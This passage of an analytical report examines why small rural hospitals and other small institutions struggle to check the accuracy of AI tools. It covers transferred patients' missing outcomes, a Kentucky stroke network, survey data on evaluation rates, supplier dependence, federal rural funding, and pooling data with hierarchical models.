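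Other methods allow for differences in transferred patients, but someone has to specify how large those differences are. The hospital can at least try several assumptions. If none of the 150 had sepsis, the tool's sensitivity is 88%. If 2% did, it is 81%, and if 10% did, it is 61%. The hospital's own records don't show which of these is closest.

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, which found 51 statistical methods for this problem, also describes giving unverified patients a second, less exact check. For a small hospital, that could mean phoning the patient's family or family doctor. Phoning the receiving hospital would be better still. The small number of cases helps here, since 150 transfers in two years means about six calls a month. Phoning about only 50 transfers, chosen at random, would save time but have an 8% chance of including none of the six missed cases.

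Asking for outcomes may also improve care. *Regular feedback on inter-hospital transfer improved the clinical outcome and survival* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports better results for badly injured patients in Taiwan after a trauma centre began giving regular feedback. The study used past records, so other changes may have contributed.

County offices can face the same problem in a more extreme form. If investigators look only at the benefit claims that a tool flags, they can count its false alarms but none of its misses. To find misses, they would also have to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims.

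### A stroke network in Kentucky

The University of Kentucky's hospital system runs a network in which the central hospital sees outcomes that the smaller ones do not. It uses software from Viz.ai to look for large vessel occlusions, blockages in the main arteries of the brain. Surgeons can often remove the clot if the patient reaches them quickly. The university adopted the software in 2020, and its stroke team was serving nearly 30 hospitals by January 2024, according to the University of Kentucky's *AI helping bring vital stroke care ‘virtually to the patient’s bedside’* (2024). The software has since reached more than 50 rural facilities, according to TechTarget's *How a cross-sector collab seeks to bridge rural healthcare's AI divide*.

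When a patient with a suspected stroke has a scan at the local hospital, the software analyses it and sends suspicious images to the phones of specialists in Lexington, who discuss the case with the local team and decide whether to transfer the patient. Justin Fraser, who directs cerebrovascular surgery there, told TechTarget that each county may have only a few cases, which makes it hard to collect data fast enough to improve procedures. The network eases that shortage by bringing together patients from many counties. The central hospital also learns the outcome of everyone it treats.

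It is less clear whether the specialists in Lexington learn about patients whom the software never flagged. According to TechTarget, only suspicious scans go to the specialists, but according to the University of Kentucky, every stroke scan reaches their phones within seconds. In *Transforming Stroke Care with Viz.ai*, a testimonial on the company's website, the Kentucky surgeon David Dornbos says that "we" screen every scan in the network in real time, which could mean that doctors look at each one or that the software does. None of these accounts describes anyone checking what later happened to unflagged patients who stayed at their local hospital. Local radiologists may well catch some of the missed blockages, but the accounts do not mention whether anyone reports those cases to Lexington.

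Karamchandani, Helms and colleagues (2022), in *Automated detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions using Viz.ai software*, tested the same product at urban and rural hospitals in a North Carolina network during 2021. Specialist radiologists read all 3,851 scans, including those the software had not flagged, and found 220 blockages in the arteries it was meant to check. The software had flagged 172 of these and missed 48, a sensitivity of 78%.

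If the radiologists had read only the flagged scans, they would have found the 172 real blockages and 109 false alarms, but none of the 48 misses. The software also did much worse on a smaller branch that surgeons can sometimes treat, flagging about 45 of 138 blockages there, based on subtracting the study's main results from its wider ones. Kentucky's results may differ because its hospitals have other scanners and may use a later version of the software, but faster treatment of the patients it flags does not show how many it misses.

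Studies of patients treated at the central hospital have the same gap. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* summarises a study of 262 patients who had clots removed at one such hospital. Transfers from hospitals with the software became 37 minutes faster, but the study could not include patients who never reached the central hospital.

Kentucky could have specialists read a random sample of unflagged scans, but the sample would need to be large. In North Carolina, 300 unflagged scans would have contained about four missed blockages. An estimate based on those four would put the software's sensitivity between 59% and 90%. Kentucky would probably find more misses with less work by tracing every patient whose final diagnosis was a major stroke and checking whether the software had flagged the scan.

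### Privacy rules and small counts

A small site that recovers its outcomes may still be unable to publish them. ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024) bars researchers who use Medicare data from reporting any count from 1 to 10, or any percentage or total that would reveal such a count. The rule protects patients' privacy. In a town of 3,000, a table showing one woman over 85 with sepsis could identify her.

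Suppose researchers use these data to study the small hospital's sepsis tool, which in one year flags 16 of 20 cases. They cannot publish the number of misses, which is four. They also cannot publish the 16 alongside the total of 20, because readers could subtract to find the four misses, or the sensitivity of 80%, which would reveal the number too. At most, they could show that the tool missed fewer than 11 of the 20 cases. At this sensitivity, the hospital would need 55 cases, or almost three years, to reach 11 misses. Reaching 11 misses in a group that makes up a tenth of its sepsis patients would take more than 27 years.

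Counts of zero can be published, which biases the published scores. A small hospital whose tool missed nobody could appear in a table with a perfect score, while one whose tool missed four people could not show its result. Readers who took the published scores as typical would overestimate how well the tool works in small places.

The rule also covers patients whom researchers exclude. If a study dropped six transferred patients because their outcomes were missing, it could not report that number, although readers would need it to judge how far off the sensitivity estimate might be.

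ResDAC suggests merging small categories. Its example combines six patients aged 85 or over with 94 aged 80 to 84 into one row of 100 people aged 80 or over. This satisfies the rule, but if a tool failed mainly in the oldest patients, the merged row would hide it. Other limits apply to data that leave the agency's research system. The Chronic Conditions Warehouse, which holds the data, does not let researchers identify a hospital alongside information on fewer than 11 patients, and CMS tells them to leave out medians when a sample is smaller than 50.

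These rules govern what researchers release from federal data. They do not stop the small hospital from studying its own four misses in full, so they most affect outsiders trying to compare small sites.

### One clinician on duty

In a busy hospital, colleagues catch many errors before anyone measures an outcome. A second doctor reads the scan, or a nurse asks why a feverish patient is going home. A remote hospital at night may have only one clinician, with nobody to notice if they follow wrong advice. At the 23 hospitals that Wymore and colleagues studied, a nurse practitioner or similar clinician working without a doctor treated 5% of the sepsis patients and 13% of those later transferred.

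Telemedicine can supply a second opinion, but remote doctors helped with only 5% of the patients who stayed, compared with 80% of those transferred. A second doctor therefore rarely saw the patients whose outcomes the hospital was most likely to record. The remote doctor may also become involved late. *The role of telehealth in sepsis care in rural emergency departments*, based on interviews with users, found that local staff had usually decided on a transfer and given much of the early care before they called.

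Several experiments show that people readily accept wrong advice from a computer. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 invented cases each, with AI recommendations that were wrong in 11 of them. The participants accepted half of the 748 wrong recommendations. On average they trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, so some may have had doubts and accepted the advice anyway. A colleague might have encouraged them to act on those doubts.

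If two clinicians each independently accepted half of the wrong recommendations, both would accept only a quarter of them. In practice, adding the second clinician would probably help less than this, because both would see the same persuasive advice.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

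Not every study finds such heavy reliance on AI. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their results with a study of 223 dermatologists, who mostly relied on their own judgement. That fits with *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when advice is harder to check. A generalist with no specialist to call therefore seems particularly at risk of accepting wrong output.

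These experiments mostly test how people respond to wrong advice, not to a missing alert. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* uses the term "omission error" for a failure to act because the software gave no prompt.

None of these accounts describes a test of clinicians working alone in remote places. Choudhury and colleagues recruited participants through an online panel and did not report where the participants worked, and Dratsch and colleagues studied radiologists reading mammograms. Remote generalists might defer to AI more than these participants did because they have less specialist knowledge to check it against, or they might defer less because they are used to deciding on their own.

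## Staff, money and dependence on suppliers

Even when a hospital has enough cases and learns their outcomes, someone has to extract the records, compare them with the tool's output and act on the result. An institution's oversight capacity is the staff time, skill, money, data access and authority it has for this work. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies and US rules on hospital AI in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. They list unequal capacity as one of the four main gaps in oversight, along with weak monitoring, weak checks for bias and unclear accountability.

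### A policy is not capacity

Suppose the invented small hospital adopts a policy that its quality committee will review every AI tool once a year. Writing the policy takes an afternoon, or less if the hospital copies a template, but carrying it out takes much more. For the sepsis tool, the hospital has to pay for a nurse's time to go through records, and someone has to understand why 16 out of 20 is weaker evidence than 320 out of 400. The hospital also needs the score the tool gave every patient, including those it did not flag, and a person with the power to switch the tool off.

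Oversight requires skilled staff, access to the tool's scores and the ability to turn the tool off, and more of one rarely makes up for the lack of another. A skilled analyst can do little without the scores. Even a complete set of scores is of limited use if only the supplier can turn the tool off when the analyst finds a serious fault.

The table shows the estimated staff time needed to carry out the checks described in earlier sections for one tool. The time for each task is an assumption, and a real hospital could easily need half or twice as much.

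| Task for the sepsis tool | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing who had sepsis | 200 selected records, 20 minutes each | 67 |
| Tracing transferred patients | 75 phone calls, 15 minutes each | 19 |
| Investigating missed cases | 4 cases, 3 hours each | 12 |
| Checking inputs and alert rates | 1 hour a month | 12 |
| Rerunning past admissions after updates | 2 updates, 4 hours each | 8 |
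| Reporting to the committee | 4 meetings, 2 hours each | 8 |
| Total | | 126 |

This is about three working weeks, or 8.4 minutes per admission. The large hospital has 20 times as many admissions but would not need 20 times as many hours, because it could check a sample of records and would have the same number of updates and meetings. If it spent three times as many hours as the small hospital, the work would take less than a minute and a half per admission.

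Few hospitals have only one tool. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed 2,203 hospitals' answers to a 2025 survey. Hospitals that used AI for at least one of 16 listed purposes used it for an average of 9.4. A small independent hospital would probably use it for fewer. If it had six tools, and the other five each took half as long to check as the sepsis tool, checking all six would take 441 hours a year. That is 11 weeks of work, or about a fifth of a full-time job, and few analysts would move to a remote town for a post that small.

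National figures suggest that hospitals assign responsibility for evaluating predictive AI much more often than they check it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, a September 2025 brief from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, defines predictive AI as any statistical or machine-learning model that gives a patient or appointment a risk score or category. Among hospitals that used it in 2024, only 3% named nobody as accountable for evaluating it, and 66% had a committee or task force to do so. But only about 58% had monitored most or all of their models after putting them into use.

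### What hospitals report about checking

The brief uses a yearly American Hospital Association survey and breaks the answers down by type of hospital. "Rural" means outside a metropolitan area. The last three columns of the table show shares of the hospitals that used predictive AI.

| Type of hospital, 2024 | Used predictive AI | Evaluated accuracy | Evaluated bias | Monitored after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
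| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Leading record supplier | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Other record suppliers | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

ONC gives higher figures in its summary: 82% of hospitals evaluated accuracy, 74% evaluated bias and 79% monitored their models. Those figures include hospitals that checked only a few of their models. ONC does not say what the breakdown by hospital type counts, but its rows average 71%, 57% and 58%, which match the shares of hospitals that checked most or all of their models. The 41% for independent hospitals is therefore comparable with the 71% for all hospitals, and comparing it with 82% would exaggerate the gap.

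A hospital could also report an evaluation without having tested anything on its own patients, because the question was what share of its models had been evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system". If a system tests a tool on 20,000 admissions and 900 come from one small member, that member can truthfully report an evaluation, although the result mostly describes patients elsewhere. An independent hospital has only its own data. Some of the gap between 76% and 41% may therefore reflect testing at the parent system's larger hospitals, which is useful but does not validate the models locally at the small site.

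The question also set no minimum number of cases, so a hospital that checked 20 sepsis cases would give the same answer as one that checked 2,000.

Among hospitals using predictive AI, 15% answered "don't know" about accuracy, 21% about bias and 18% about monitoring. The survey went to each hospital's chief executive, who was asked to pass it to whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology. If the brief counts the "don't know" hospitals in the same total as the rest, as its notes suggest, then nearly all the hospitals outside the 82% didn't know, and hardly any said they had checked none of their models for accuracy. Some of them may have a parent company that runs the checks. But a hospital is in a poor position to act on test results if its best-informed person cannot say whether anyone has tested the tool.

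Only 51% of hospitals replied to the survey. ONC weighted the answers to allow for differences in size, ownership, location and system membership, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences. Hospitals without staff to run an AI tool may also have lacked staff to complete the survey, in which case the true rates of use and checking would be lower than reported. The answers were self-reported, and nobody verified them.

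The figures probably reflect fewer separate decisions than there are hospitals. For-profit hospitals reported the highest rates, at 83% for accuracy, 83% for bias and 81% for monitoring. A few large chains giving the same answer for every hospital they own could easily produce rates that high and that similar.

In 2024, about a fifth of hospitals, whether independent or in a system, rural or urban, were using predictive AI and could not say they had checked most of their models for accuracy. Of independent hospitals, 37% used predictive AI, and 59% of those had not checked most of their models or did not know whether they had, which makes about 22% of all independent hospitals. The same calculation gives 21% for system members, 22% for rural hospitals and 20% for urban ones. Independent hospitals had a similar share to system members because they checked less but also used less. The shares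 will not stay similar if independent hospitals adopt tools faster than they learn to check them.

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of independent hospitals using predictive AI rose from 31% to 37%. The share of these users that evaluated the AI's accuracy went from 44% to 41%, while among users belonging to hospital systems it rose from 66% to 76%. The 41% figure rests on only about 170 hospitals, so the three-point fall could easily be chance, but independent hospitals clearly did not improve as much as system members.

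### Earlier and later surveys

Paige Nong and colleagues studied the 2023 round of the same survey, which 2,425 hospitals answered. About 65% used predictive models. Of these, 61% evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*. The 61% is close to the federal figure for hospitals that checked most or all of their models, which rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. Comparing the 61% with the 82% in the federal summary for 2024 would suggest faster progress.

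Nong and colleagues found that local evaluation was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had high profit margins or belonged to a hospital system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. This doesn't show that building models leads hospitals to test them, because a hospital that employs data scientists can do both. The researchers suggest several reasons why other hospitals don't test, including cost, a lack of technical skill and no financial reward, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Some hospitals may also underestimate the harm a tool could do, or believe that nobody requires them to check.

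Brian Whitacre, an economist at Oklahoma State University, and his team compared the 2023 answers of 1,018 rural hospitals and 1,301 urban ones. They found that 51% of the rural hospitals and 81% of the urban ones used AI, according to *AI use is growing in healthcare* (Taylor, 2026). The federal brief gives 48% and 77% for the same year. The two analyses probably left out different hospitals and answers, but the gap is about 30 points in both. Whitacre's paper was still under peer review in the summer of 2026.

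*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the 2024 answers to examine how many kinds of checks hospitals combined. Among hospitals using predictive models, 47% evaluated accuracy, evaluated bias and monitored performance for most or all of their models. A third did none of these. Of that third, 28% were already using generative AI within their record systems, so they had adopted tools that write text without having a routine for checking their simpler predictive models.

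Those tools have spread quickly. In the newest results, from 2025, Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. The most common use was writing notes from recorded appointments, at 73%. Critical access hospitals were about eight percentage points less likely than similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but the difference for generative AI was small enough to be due to chance.

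The lower 2025 figures do not show a decline from the earlier ones, because the sources treated "don't know" answers differently. Richwine and colleagues counted them as not using AI and report that 57% of hospitals had predictive AI built into the record system. The federal brief for 2024 left those answers out and put the figure at 71%.

Small hospitals are rapidly adopting tools that write text, but the 2025 study reports nothing on evaluation, so it is not known how many of them check the text systematically. The American Hospital Association (2026) has since sent out a survey form that includes questions on adoption and use.

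### System membership, record supplier or rurality

In the raw figures for 2024, hospitals' use of predictive AI differed most by system membership. The gap was 49 percentage points between system members and independent hospitals, 40 between customers of the leading record supplier and other hospitals, and 25 between urban and rural hospitals. These groups overlap, however. A small rural hospital may also be independent, short of money and using a less common record system, so the raw gaps cannot show which of these factors matters.

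Richwine and colleagues separated them by comparing hospitals that were alike in the other characteristics the researchers could measure. The table shows how much more or less likely each kind of hospital was to use predictive AI in 2025.

| Characteristic | Difference in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a system | +24 | 19 to 30 |
| Uses Epic's record system | +21 | 17 to 25 |
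| Operating margin in the top fifth | +13 | 8 to 17 |
| Critical access status | −8 | −13 to −3 |
| Urban rather than rural location | 0 | −4 to 4 |

A rural hospital that belonged to a system and used Epic was about as likely to have predictive AI as a similar urban one, so rural location on its own explains almost none of the gap between rural and urban hospitals.

Location may still matter. A remote hospital may be small, independent or poor because few people live nearby, and the calculation removes any effect location has through those factors. The result is more useful for deciding what to change, because a hospital can join a system or share staff with one but cannot move closer to a city.

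Chen and Yan (2026), in *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, analysed the same survey differently. They counted hospitals that used a type of AI both inside and outside the record system, and found members of hospital systems 31 to 40 percentage points ahead after adjustment. Rural and urban hospitals did not differ significantly on this measure. When Chen and Yan counted use in either place, rural hospitals were 7 points less likely to use older predictive models that do not involve machine learning, and they used generative AI for about 0.5 fewer purposes on average. The analysis did not adjust for record supplier, which may be partly why its figures for system membership are higher. Chen and Yan also tested many outcomes, and warn that some of the significant results may be due to chance.

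In 2024, a hospital's use of generative AI seemed to depend more on who supplied its electronic records than on whether it belonged to a hospital system. Everson and colleagues found that 49% of hospitals with Epic already used generative AI in their records, compared with 16% of those with Oracle, 14% with Meditech and 3% with CPSI/Evident. After adjustment, Epic's customers were 22 percentage points more likely than Oracle's to be using it or planning to within a year. Independent hospitals were only 2 points behind system members, a gap that could be due to chance. But the adjustment also accounted for experience with predictive AI, which system members tend to have more of, so it may have removed much of their advantage.

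These comparisons all concern who uses AI. The published figures on who checks it, by system, supplier and location, are unadjusted. The share of hospitals evaluating accuracy was 35 points higher among system members than among independent hospitals, 28 points higher among the leading supplier's customers than among others, and 15 points higher among urban hospitals than among rural ones. The gaps fall in the same order as for use, and Nong and colleagues also linked system membership to local evaluation, so membership is probably the best single explanation. It is uncertain how much of its apparent effect is due to money or to the record supplier.

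Belonging to a larger hospital system could help a small hospital oversee AI. Oklahoma State University's *Closing the AI divide* (2026) describes Mercy Hospital in Ada, Oklahoma, a rural member of the larger Mercy system. The hospital uses AI to summarise patients' histories, suggest diagnoses and look for urgent problems on scans. Its chief medical officer, Benjamin Lynch, says Mercy works with data scientists and health professionals to vet these tools before, during and after their introduction. An independent hospital would have to find those people itself. This is the hospital's own account, and it does not include the number of cases from Ada among those Mercy examines.

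Membership can also move authority away from the site. If the parent company chooses a tool for all its hospitals, a doctor in a small one who distrusts it may have to persuade a committee in another city. The parent will have far more cases to judge by, and if the tool works well everywhere else, the committee may give little weight to a few misses at the smallest site.

### Tools that come with the record system

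Most small hospitals that use predictive AI get it from the company that supplies their electronic records. In 2024, 90% of the critical access hospitals that used predictive AI had models from their record supplier, and 36% had models from another company, according to ONC. At other hospitals that used it, the figures were 77% and 56%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because some hospitals had both.

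Surprisingly, 44% of critical access hospitals also reported models they had developed themselves. Richwine and colleagues think "self-developed" mostly means a modified commercial product. The term may also cover models developed by a hospital's parent system, since 55% of hospitals in a system gave this answer, compared with 23% of independent hospitals.

A small hospital benefits from getting a tool with its record system because the supplier connects the tool to the records, maintains it and fixes faults, none of which the hospital could easily do itself. But a tool that comes as a feature of software already in use can go live without anyone deciding whether it is worth having. Buying a tool separately requires that decision, because there is usually a price and a contract. If nobody has to make it, the hospital may never ask for evidence about the tool.

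The hospital may also lack information that only the supplier has. It needs to know how many patients the supplier tested the tool on, and what kind of hospitals they came from, to judge whether the results apply to its own patients. Staff need to know the alert threshold, and whether they can change it, to use the tool safely. The best threshold for Epic's second sepsis tool varied widely even between large health systems, so a default setting could work well at one hospital and poorly at another. The hospital also needs notice of every update to monitor the tool, because staff could otherwise spend weeks looking for a local cause of a change that the supplier made.

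Health leaders in Minnesota face similar problems. In an abstract in *2025 Advances in Learning Health System Sciences (AiLHSS) Conference*, Nong, Schulte and colleagues name supplier transparency, governance and the allocation of resources among the significant challenges for health systems. A federal rule has required suppliers of certified record systems to give users information for evaluating AI tools. This helps with data access, but the information is of little use to a hospital where nobody can interpret measures such as the C-statistic.

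Access to patients' outcomes also depends partly on record systems. *Revisiting the rural and urban divide in hospital health information technology adoption* reports that in 2023, rural hospitals were 20 percentage points less likely than metropolitan ones to have electronic access to patient information from outside providers. Adjusting for other hospital characteristics narrowed the gap to 8 points. A hospital without this access has to telephone for the final diagnosis of every patient it transfers.

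A small hospital has little bargaining power. It can refuse a separate product, but it can hardly replace its whole record system to avoid one sepsis score built into it. Jordan Everson, who used to work in the federal health department's information technology office, told KFF Health News that rural organisations run a "pretty high" risk of signing contracts they will regret.

Generative AI spreads this dependence across more companies. Richwine and colleagues report that in 2025, 85% of hospitals using it had tools from companies other than their record supplier, and 61% had tools from their record supplier. Outside products were especially common for chatbots that talk to patients. These tools are easier to drop because they need less access to the records. But a hospital with three suppliers has to read three sets of test results and follow three streams of updates. It also has to work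 out which company is responsible when a note from one company's product enters another company's record system.

Suppliers also provide much of the advice on how to use AI. The National Rural Health Association, which represents rural providers, is producing webinars and toolkits on AI together with Viz.ai, which sells the stroke software used in Kentucky. TechTarget reports that the partners intend to help rural hospitals understand what AI can do and how to use it. Viz.ai knows a lot about both, but a hospital should still get advice from somebody else on whether to buy such software and when to stop using it.

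Suppliers can also depend on health systems. Billings Clinic, a Montana health system with a wide rural network, is helping its record supplier, Oracle Health, develop and test new AI tools. The clinic's chief healthcare analytics officer calls it Oracle Health's only "showcase site" for this work, according to TechTarget's *Rural providers eye AI, remote care tech for RHTP investment*. Smaller hospitals with the same record system may benefit from having a rural network among the testers. They would benefit more if they could see the results, including how the tools performed at the network's smallest sites.

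### The $50 billion rural health programme

Congress created the Rural Health Transformation Program in 2025. It provides $50 billion over five years, an average of $200 million a year for each state. The program was meant to soften the rural effects of the law that created it, which is expected to reduce spending on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people with low incomes, by more than $900 billion over ten years. Only part of that reduction will fall on rural hospitals, but some of them will receive money for new technology while losing money for ordinary care.

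States plan to spend some of this money on AI. KFF Health News reviewed their plans and found much interest in automating office work such as notes, billing codes and insurers' advance approvals. Several states' plans go beyond office work. Mississippi wants software to guide ambulance crews in triage, routing and treatment, and Utah is interested in AI that handles requests for repeat prescriptions. New Hampshire's plan mentions identifying patients at high risk of harm from their medicines. Kentucky will explore chatbots that coach people on their health.

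These uses need very different amounts of checking. A doctor who was in the room can correct a bad note. If software directs an ambulance to the wrong hospital, the crew may never learn that another would have been better, and a rural service may see only a few such cases a year.

The federal reporting rules do not reflect this difference. A spokesman for CMS, the agency in charge, told KFF Health News that it has no reporting requirements specific to AI, though it is working on a form for states to report their overall progress and outcomes. In the Oklahoma State University article, Whitacre says the programme promotes AI without guidelines on what hospitals should use it for or how they should evaluate it.

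Many state applications mention tracking only how many organisations or people use the tools. Vermont's rule for note-writing software is one example. Some states ask for more, but their measures would not necessarily reveal an unsafe tool. Texas has chosen cost savings, and software that missed sick patients might at first do well on that measure. Wisconsin lists patient outcomes and productivity as possible measures. Connecticut comes closest to measuring accuracy. It will track how often patient-monitoring devices trigger accurate alerts, which would show how many alerts were false but not how many emergencies the devices missed.

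Money should not be the main obstacle to checking. At an assumed $60 an hour, the 441 hours of work at the small hospital would cost about $26,000 a year. The same work at all of the nearly 1,400 critical access hospitals would cost about $37 million, less than 0.4% of the programme's average yearly spending. Even if the true cost were five times as high, it would be under 2%.

Finding people to do the work is harder. Qian Huang, the rural health researcher, told KFF Health News that clinicians and staff may not have time even for training in AI. Some AI tools might free up time. Jennifer Bryan, a family doctor at Hattiesburg Clinic in Mississippi, told TechTarget that note-writing software saves each physician an estimated hour to an hour and a half a day. At one hour a day over 230 working days, one physician would save 230 hours a year, nearly twice the time needed to monitor the sepsis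 tool. But this is one doctor's estimate, and she values the time because it gives staff a rest and helps keep care available to patients. A clinic would have to set aside some of those hours for checking AI tools.

The funding also ends after five years. A state can pay for software and training in the first year, but somebody has to monitor a tool for as long as it is in use. By the calculations in earlier sections, the small hospital would see only 100 sepsis cases in five years. If the grant pays for both the tool and the analyst, the analyst may leave when the money runs out while the hospital keeps using the tool. Several states plan to fund groups that help rural facilities choose or monitor AI, which would at least spread the work over more sites.

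### A county office, a court and a school

The same five parts of oversight capacity apply outside health care, though in different proportions. The following examples are invented and do not show how common the problem is. Suppose a county of 7,000 people has a child protection office, a court and a small school district, each using a tool that predicts risk.

| Place and prediction | Cases a year | Events a year | Time to check the observed/expected ratio |
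|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection: a reported child will enter foster care | 120 reports | 12 | about 6 years |
| Court: a released defendant will miss a hearing | 40 releases | 6 | about 11 years |
| School: a pupil will drop out within a year | 300 pupils | 3 | about 25 years |

The last column uses the same target as the sepsis example, an interval from 0.8 to 1.25. The three waits are about as long as the small hospital's or longer, and there are fewer staff. The child protection office might have a supervisor and two caseworkers, who probably know nothing about calibration, although they know a great deal about families.

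Their outcomes are also harder to interpret. Whether a child enters foster care depends partly on the caseworkers' own recommendation. If a high score makes them more likely to recommend foster care, the tool will seem accurate because they followed it. At the court, a defendant whom the judge keeps in jail cannot miss a hearing, so nobody can tell whether a high score was right. The school can at least see which pupils leave, but if teachers help a pupil because of a warning and the pupil stays, the warning will look like a false alarm.

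The three also differ in authority. The judge can disregard the score, so it is relatively easy to limit the harm from a bad tool, but the judge may have no access to past scores and so no way to learn that the tool is bad. The child protection office could be in the opposite position, with access to its own files but required by a state agency to use the tool. A hospital's policy on AI would not help either of them much, because each lacks something different.

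A small caseload does make one kind of check practical. With 120 reports a year, the supervisor could read each one before seeing the tool's score and write down how urgent it seems. At 15 minutes a report, this would take 30 hours a year. It would produce a short list of cases in which the tool and an experienced person disagree, and show how often the caseworkers side with the tool in those cases. It would not measure the tool's accuracy, because the supervisor may be wrong too.

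Text is often easier to check than a risk score. If the county clerk uses a language model to draft the minutes of 24 meetings a year, somebody who attended can read every draft. A letter refusing a benefit needs more care, because the recipient may not know the rules well enough to spot a mistake. The clerk would have to compare the reasons in the letter with the case file.

A small site can also have only part of the capacity it needs for oversight. The postmistress in Dalmellington had evidence of a fault, but only the supplier could trace the other affected branches and correct the program.

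## Pooling data and borrowing strength from other sites

Twenty hospitals as small as the invented one would together see 400 sepsis cases a year, as many as the large hospital sees alone. If they all use the same tool and it flags 80% of those cases, the combined interval for its sensitivity runs from 76% to 84%, compared with 58% to 92% for one hospital. But the combined figure is an average, so a hospital that wants to know how well the tool works for its own patients still has to judge how closely it resembles the other nineteen.

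US health officials have already faced the problem of low case numbers in ordinary measures of rural care, such as death rates. The RUPRI Health Panel, a group of rural policy researchers, wrote in its *Health Panel Comment Letter* (2019) that low case volume may be the hardest part of measuring rural quality. In 2018, CMS asked the National Quality Forum, which reviews health-care quality measures, for statistical advice. The Forum convened five experts, whose conclusions appear in the National Quality Forum's *Addressing Low Case-Volume in Healthcare Performance Measurement of Rural Providers* (2019). They did not consider AI, but a tool's sensitivity is a percentage like a death rate, so most of their advice also applies to AI tools.

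### Combining years or hospitals

The simplest way to get more cases is to combine several years of data. Five years at the small hospital would supply 100 sepsis cases and narrow the interval to between 71% and 87%. Combining years assumes that the tool, the patients and local practice stayed the same. If the tool caught 80% of cases for four years and 60% in the fifth, the five-year figure would be 76%, making a 20-point drop look like a small dip.

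The panel preferred to keep the older years but give them less weight. Suppose this year's cases count in full, last year's count half, the year before's a quarter, and so on over five years. The hospital would have the equivalent of about 56 equally weighted cases, and the estimate after the same decline would be 70%. The panel would set the weights from the data, so that a site with few cases would rely more on its past than a site with many.

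Pooling data from several hospitals avoids the wait but assumes that the hospitals are alike. If the tool catches 81% of cases at nineteen hospitals and 60% at the twentieth, the combined figure is 80%, which hides the problem at the twentieth. The panel also warned that choosing which hospitals to combine is subjective, and that a shared score may give each hospital less reason to improve.

Neither method recovers missing outcomes. If hospitals lose track of missed cases because they transfer those patients, pooling makes the sensitivity estimate look more precise without making it more accurate. Waiting longer to collect data at one hospital has the same problem. Including the hospitals that receive the transfers would help if someone matches the records.

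Pooling doesn't save much staff time either. Of the estimated 126 hours a year needed to check the sepsis tool, 86 are for establishing who had sepsis and tracing transferred patients, and each hospital would still have to do that work.

The panel also considered changing what hospitals measure. For example, recording how long a patient waited for a drug gives more information per patient than recording only whether the patient received it. A hospital could also record how many hours before diagnosis the sepsis tool raised its alert. However, a few extreme values can distort the average of these times, and the average leaves out patients who never triggered an alert. Another proposal was to compare rural hospitals only with each other. The panel thought this could make comparisons fairer, but it adds no cases and cannot show whether rural hospitals as a group do worse than others.

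### How a hierarchical model weights a small site

The panel's main recommendation was to borrow strength, which means using data from other sites or years to steady an estimate for a small site. The usual method is a hierarchical model. It assumes that sensitivity varies from site to site around a network average, then estimates each site's sensitivity as a weighted average of its own result and the network's. The weight on the site's own result is

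between-site variance / (between-site variance + sampling variance)

The between-site variance measures how much the sites' true values differ. The sampling variance measures how far chance is likely to move one site's result from its true value, so it is larger when the site has fewer cases.

Suppose the tool's sensitivity averages 80% across the network, with a standard deviation between sites of 5 percentage points. In one year, it flags 12 of the small hospital's 20 cases, or 60%.

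1. The between-site variance is 5², or 25.
2. The sampling variance is 60 × 40 / 20, or 120.
3. The weight on the hospital's own result is 25 / 145, or about 17%.
4. The estimate therefore moves 17% of the way from 80% to 60%, which gives about 77%.

If the tool flags 60% of the large hospital's 400 cases, the sampling variance is only 6, so the weight is 81% and the estimate is about 64%. Statisticians call this pull towards the average "shrinkage".

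The table shows how the estimate depends on the number of cases and on how much the sites differ. In every row, the tool flagged 60% of the site's own cases.

| Sepsis cases | Standard deviation between sites | Weight on own result | Estimated sensitivity | Chance that true sensitivity is below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 points | 17% | 77% | 7% |
| 20 | 10 points | 45% | 71% | 45% |
| 100 | 5 points | 51% | 70% | 52% |
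| 400 | 5 points | 81% | 64% | over 99% |

The panel recommended publishing exceedance probabilities, like those in the last column, because they combine the estimate and its uncertainty in one number that patients can understand. But the number also depends on the model. The small hospital would have about an 82% chance of a true sensitivity below 70% if judged by its 20 cases alone, but the hierarchical model reduces this to 7%.

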